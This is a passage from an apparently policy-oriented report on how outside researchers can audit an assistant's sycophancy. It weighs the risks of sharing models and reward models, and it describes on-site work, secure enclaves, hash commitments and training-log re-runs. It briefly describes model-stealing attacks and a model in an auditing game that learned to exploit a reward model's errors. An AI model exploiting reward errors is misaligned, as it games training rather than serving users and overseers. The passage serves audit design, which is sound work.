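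Each additional question weakens the protection, so researchers would have to choose their questions in advance. They would also need to check the classifier against human judgments, perhaps using conversations that users had agreed to share.

### Copying the model

Outsiders can learn a lot about a model through an ordinary API. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used APIs to reverse engineer models' characteristics, extract training data, and train new models on an existing model's answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using the detailed probabilities the API provided. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

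The attack recovers only one layer of a model, but it gives developers reason to be careful about sharing probabilities. Most tests for sycophancy don't need them. Sending 2,400 prompts to each of ten checkpoints would produce 24,000 text answers, and a busy commercial customer could easily use that many in a day.

Copies of recent checkpoints are much riskier. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and a checkpoint from before safety training may help with requests that the released model refuses. Researchers can reduce both risks by sending their prompts to checkpoints that stay on the developer's computers, though the developer might still have to screen the prompts.

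### Exploiting the reward model

A reward model condenses the judgments of many paid labelers. If a competitor could submit unlimited answers and see their exact scores, it could use those scores to train its own assistant. It could also search for answers that score well for bad reasons.

A published, detailed list of a reward model's errors could spread across the web and end up in a later model's pretraining data. That model might then learn to exploit the errors, as the model in Anthropic's auditing game did.

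A developer can avoid most of these problems by returning only a total. The individual results for 1,000 pairs of answers contain up to 1,000 bits, while a single number between 0 and 1,000 contains less than 10. That is very little to train on, considering that OLMo 3's developers used about 260,000 preference pairs. The developer should also require researchers to submit every pair before they see a result, so that they can't keep adjusting an answer until its score rises. And it has to limit the number of tests, because someone who submitted pairs one at a time could recover every individual result.

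### Staff who move to rivals, and documents that end up in court

Anthropic and OpenAI also worry that evaluators who work inside their offices could take proprietary information to competitors, Reuters reported. A confidentiality agreement may not reassure them much, because a developer can't count on winning compensation from a rival after a leak. xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its employees and encouraging them to steal secrets, including source code, but in June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case for the second time. She held that asking new employees about their past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

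Developers already accept this risk with their own employees, who know far more than a visitor would and often change jobs. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. A developer that wants to stop evaluators from working with two companies at once would do better to restrict individuals than whole organizations, because few organizations can do this work and other developers could be left without an evaluator.

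When a confidential reward caused the behavior, secrecy rules can also stop researchers from publishing that finding. The developer and the researcher could agree beforehand on wording the researcher may publish, such as "a reward based on user approval caused between a quarter and a half of the increase". The public would then learn roughly how much the reward contributed, but not its formula or exact weight.

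The risk of lawsuits gives developers another reason for caution. Suppose an engineer writes in a message that the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings "broke" the model, and later tests show that the engineer was wrong. An outsider who sees only the message might publish the mistaken explanation, and plaintiffs might then quote it.

Developers should therefore be able to correct factual errors before publication, and Brundage and colleagues recommend a formal process for this that protects the conclusions from undue influence. In practice, it is hard to limit developers to factual corrections. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI commented on it, although they stood by their findings. A developer could instead publish its disagreement next to the report. The damage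 an accurate finding might do to a developer in court isn't a good reason to suppress it, and a court could order the developer to produce the underlying records anyway.

### Ways to give access without giving away the materials

| Arrangement | What researchers get | What stays with the developer | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site work | Use of internal records and systems | Copies of the materials | METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack |
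| Secure enclave | The output of a program that both sides have approved | The model and data | Small pilots |
| Aggregate statistics | Totals and percentages | Individual conversations and scores | Developers publish some from their own logs |
| Delayed release | Old checkpoints or reward models | Current ones | Occasional releases of old weights |
| Cryptographic proof | A result and proof that a particular model produced it | The model | Research prototypes |

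On-site work is the most flexible, because researchers can follow up on unexpected findings. But only a few people can do it, and it doesn't guarantee full access. Goyal and colleagues note that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices couldn't query the main model involved.

A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer, designed to stop even the computer's owner from reading or altering what runs inside it. The developer loads its model and the researcher loads a test. The hardware then signs a statement identifying the program it ran, so each side can check that the other didn't change the program. In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined described a pilot of this kind of evaluation with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The pilot used a small public model in place of a secret one.

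Enclaves can be vulnerable to anyone with physical access to the server. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted the signing keys from several enclave systems using equipment attached to the server's memory. If the developer owns the server, it has that access, so a computer at a neutral site would be safer.

Delayed release works because secrets lose value over time. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so competitors would probably learn little about its current models from an April 2025 checkpoint. The reward data might be more sensitive if OpenAI still uses it. xAI released the weights of its first Grok base model in March 2024, a few months after Grok's launch, but a base model alone doesn't include any of the later training stages.

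A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer prove, without revealing a model, that it produced a particular result. These proofs are slow to produce for large models. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving the scores of 2,000 answers would take about 500 hours on one machine. Newer methods may be faster, and the developer could divide the work among many machines.

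### A test with 1,000 pairs of answers

A researcher could test a commercial reward model without seeing its scores. The researcher writes 1,000 prompts in which a user makes a mistake, with two answers to each. One answer flatters the user and the other corrects the mistake, but they are similar in length and confidence. The developer scores all 2,000 answers and returns only the number of pairs in which the flattering answer scored higher.

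Suppose the number is 620. The 95 percent interval is:

0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000) = 0.62 ± 0.03

The reward model therefore scores flattery higher in about 59 to 65 percent of cases like these. This range assumes the prompts are independent. If the researcher made them by slightly rewording 50 questions, the range should be wider.

The reward model's weights, its training data and the individual scores all stay secret. The size of the preference also stays secret, which is a problem for attribution. If the flattering answer wins 620 of 1,000 pairs by 0.1 each and loses the other 380 by 1.0 each, the correction scores 0.318 higher on average despite losing most pairs. Light training on this reward could therefore make an assistant flatter less. The developer should also return the average gap between the two answers' scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. That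 would show which answer scores higher on average without revealing the reward's scale. The researcher would still need to know how much this reward counted in training.

Nobody could tell from the total alone whether the developer had cheated. The developer could make up the number, score the answers with a different reward model, or run several versions of the reward model and report the best result. It could also recognize the test and temporarily lower the scores of flattering answers.

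A *cryptographic hash*, a short code that anyone can calculate from a file, makes some of this cheating harder because in practice nobody can find a second file with the same code. The developer records the result for each pair, adds a secret random number to each record, and sends the researcher the hashes of all 1,000 records along with the total. Without the random numbers, the researcher could hash both possible results and see which one matched. The hashes commit the developer to every result without revealing any individual result.

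The researcher then chooses 50 pairs at random. The developer reveals those 50 records and scores the pairs again while the researcher watches. If the true total was 720, the developer must have changed at least 100 results to get 620, and there is less than a 1 percent chance that the 50 include none of them. Someone also has to confirm that the 1,000 hidden records add up to 620. A neutral third party could do that, or the developer could use a type of commitment that lets people add hidden values.

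These checks show that the developer reported its scores honestly, but not that the scores came from the reward model it used to train the assistant.

### Is it the real reward model?

The developer can help by publishing hashes of its checkpoints, reward models and data when it releases an assistant. If OpenAI had done this for the April 2025 update, before the complaints began, researchers could now check whether a file from OpenAI matched the one it hashed at release. Researchers can't tell from a hash whether the developer used the file in training, so they also have to compare the files with training records.

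Outside researchers could use the training log to check whether the reward model they were given is the one used in training. The log should contain the assistant's practice answers and the reward for each. The researchers pick 300 answers at random and score them again with the supplied model. If all 300 scores match the log, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the logged scores came from something else.

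The same log can reveal a reward that the developer did not disclose. If an answer's total reward is 0.74, but the disclosed rewards, multiplied by their weights, add up to 0.62, an undisclosed reward or adjustment must account for the other 0.12.

A dishonest developer could fake the log too, so researchers can check it by re-running part of the training. They start from one checkpoint, apply the recorded data and rewards, and see whether they arrive at the next checkpoint. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed methods of this kind in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The match won't be exact, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so the researchers and the developer have to agree on a tolerance. In reinforcement learning, the researchers should reuse the answers in the log, because if the model writes new ones, its training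 will soon diverge from the original run.

Random checks are good at finding widespread fraud but can easily miss a small change. If a developer divides a training run into 100 segments and fakes five, researchers who re-run 20 at random have a 32 percent chance of missing all five. They would have to re-run 45 to reduce that chance below 5 percent. It makes more sense to start with the segments in which flattery rose sharply. If post-training costs as much as Olmo 3's, about $440,000, re-running a fifth of it would cost at most about $88,000.

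Researchers can also check for missing training data by counting examples. If a run had 10,000 steps with 128 examples in each, the model processed 1.28 million examples. A developer that supplies 1 million and says it used each of them once has left some out.

Finally, researchers have to confirm that these files belong to the assistant that people used. They can send the same prompts to the last checkpoint and to the public API, and compare how often each possible answer appears. This prevents a developer from giving them the complete records of a cleaner model that it never released. The comparison works only while the API still offers that version. For a withdrawn model, researchers would need a hash from the time of its release or old answers that users had saved.
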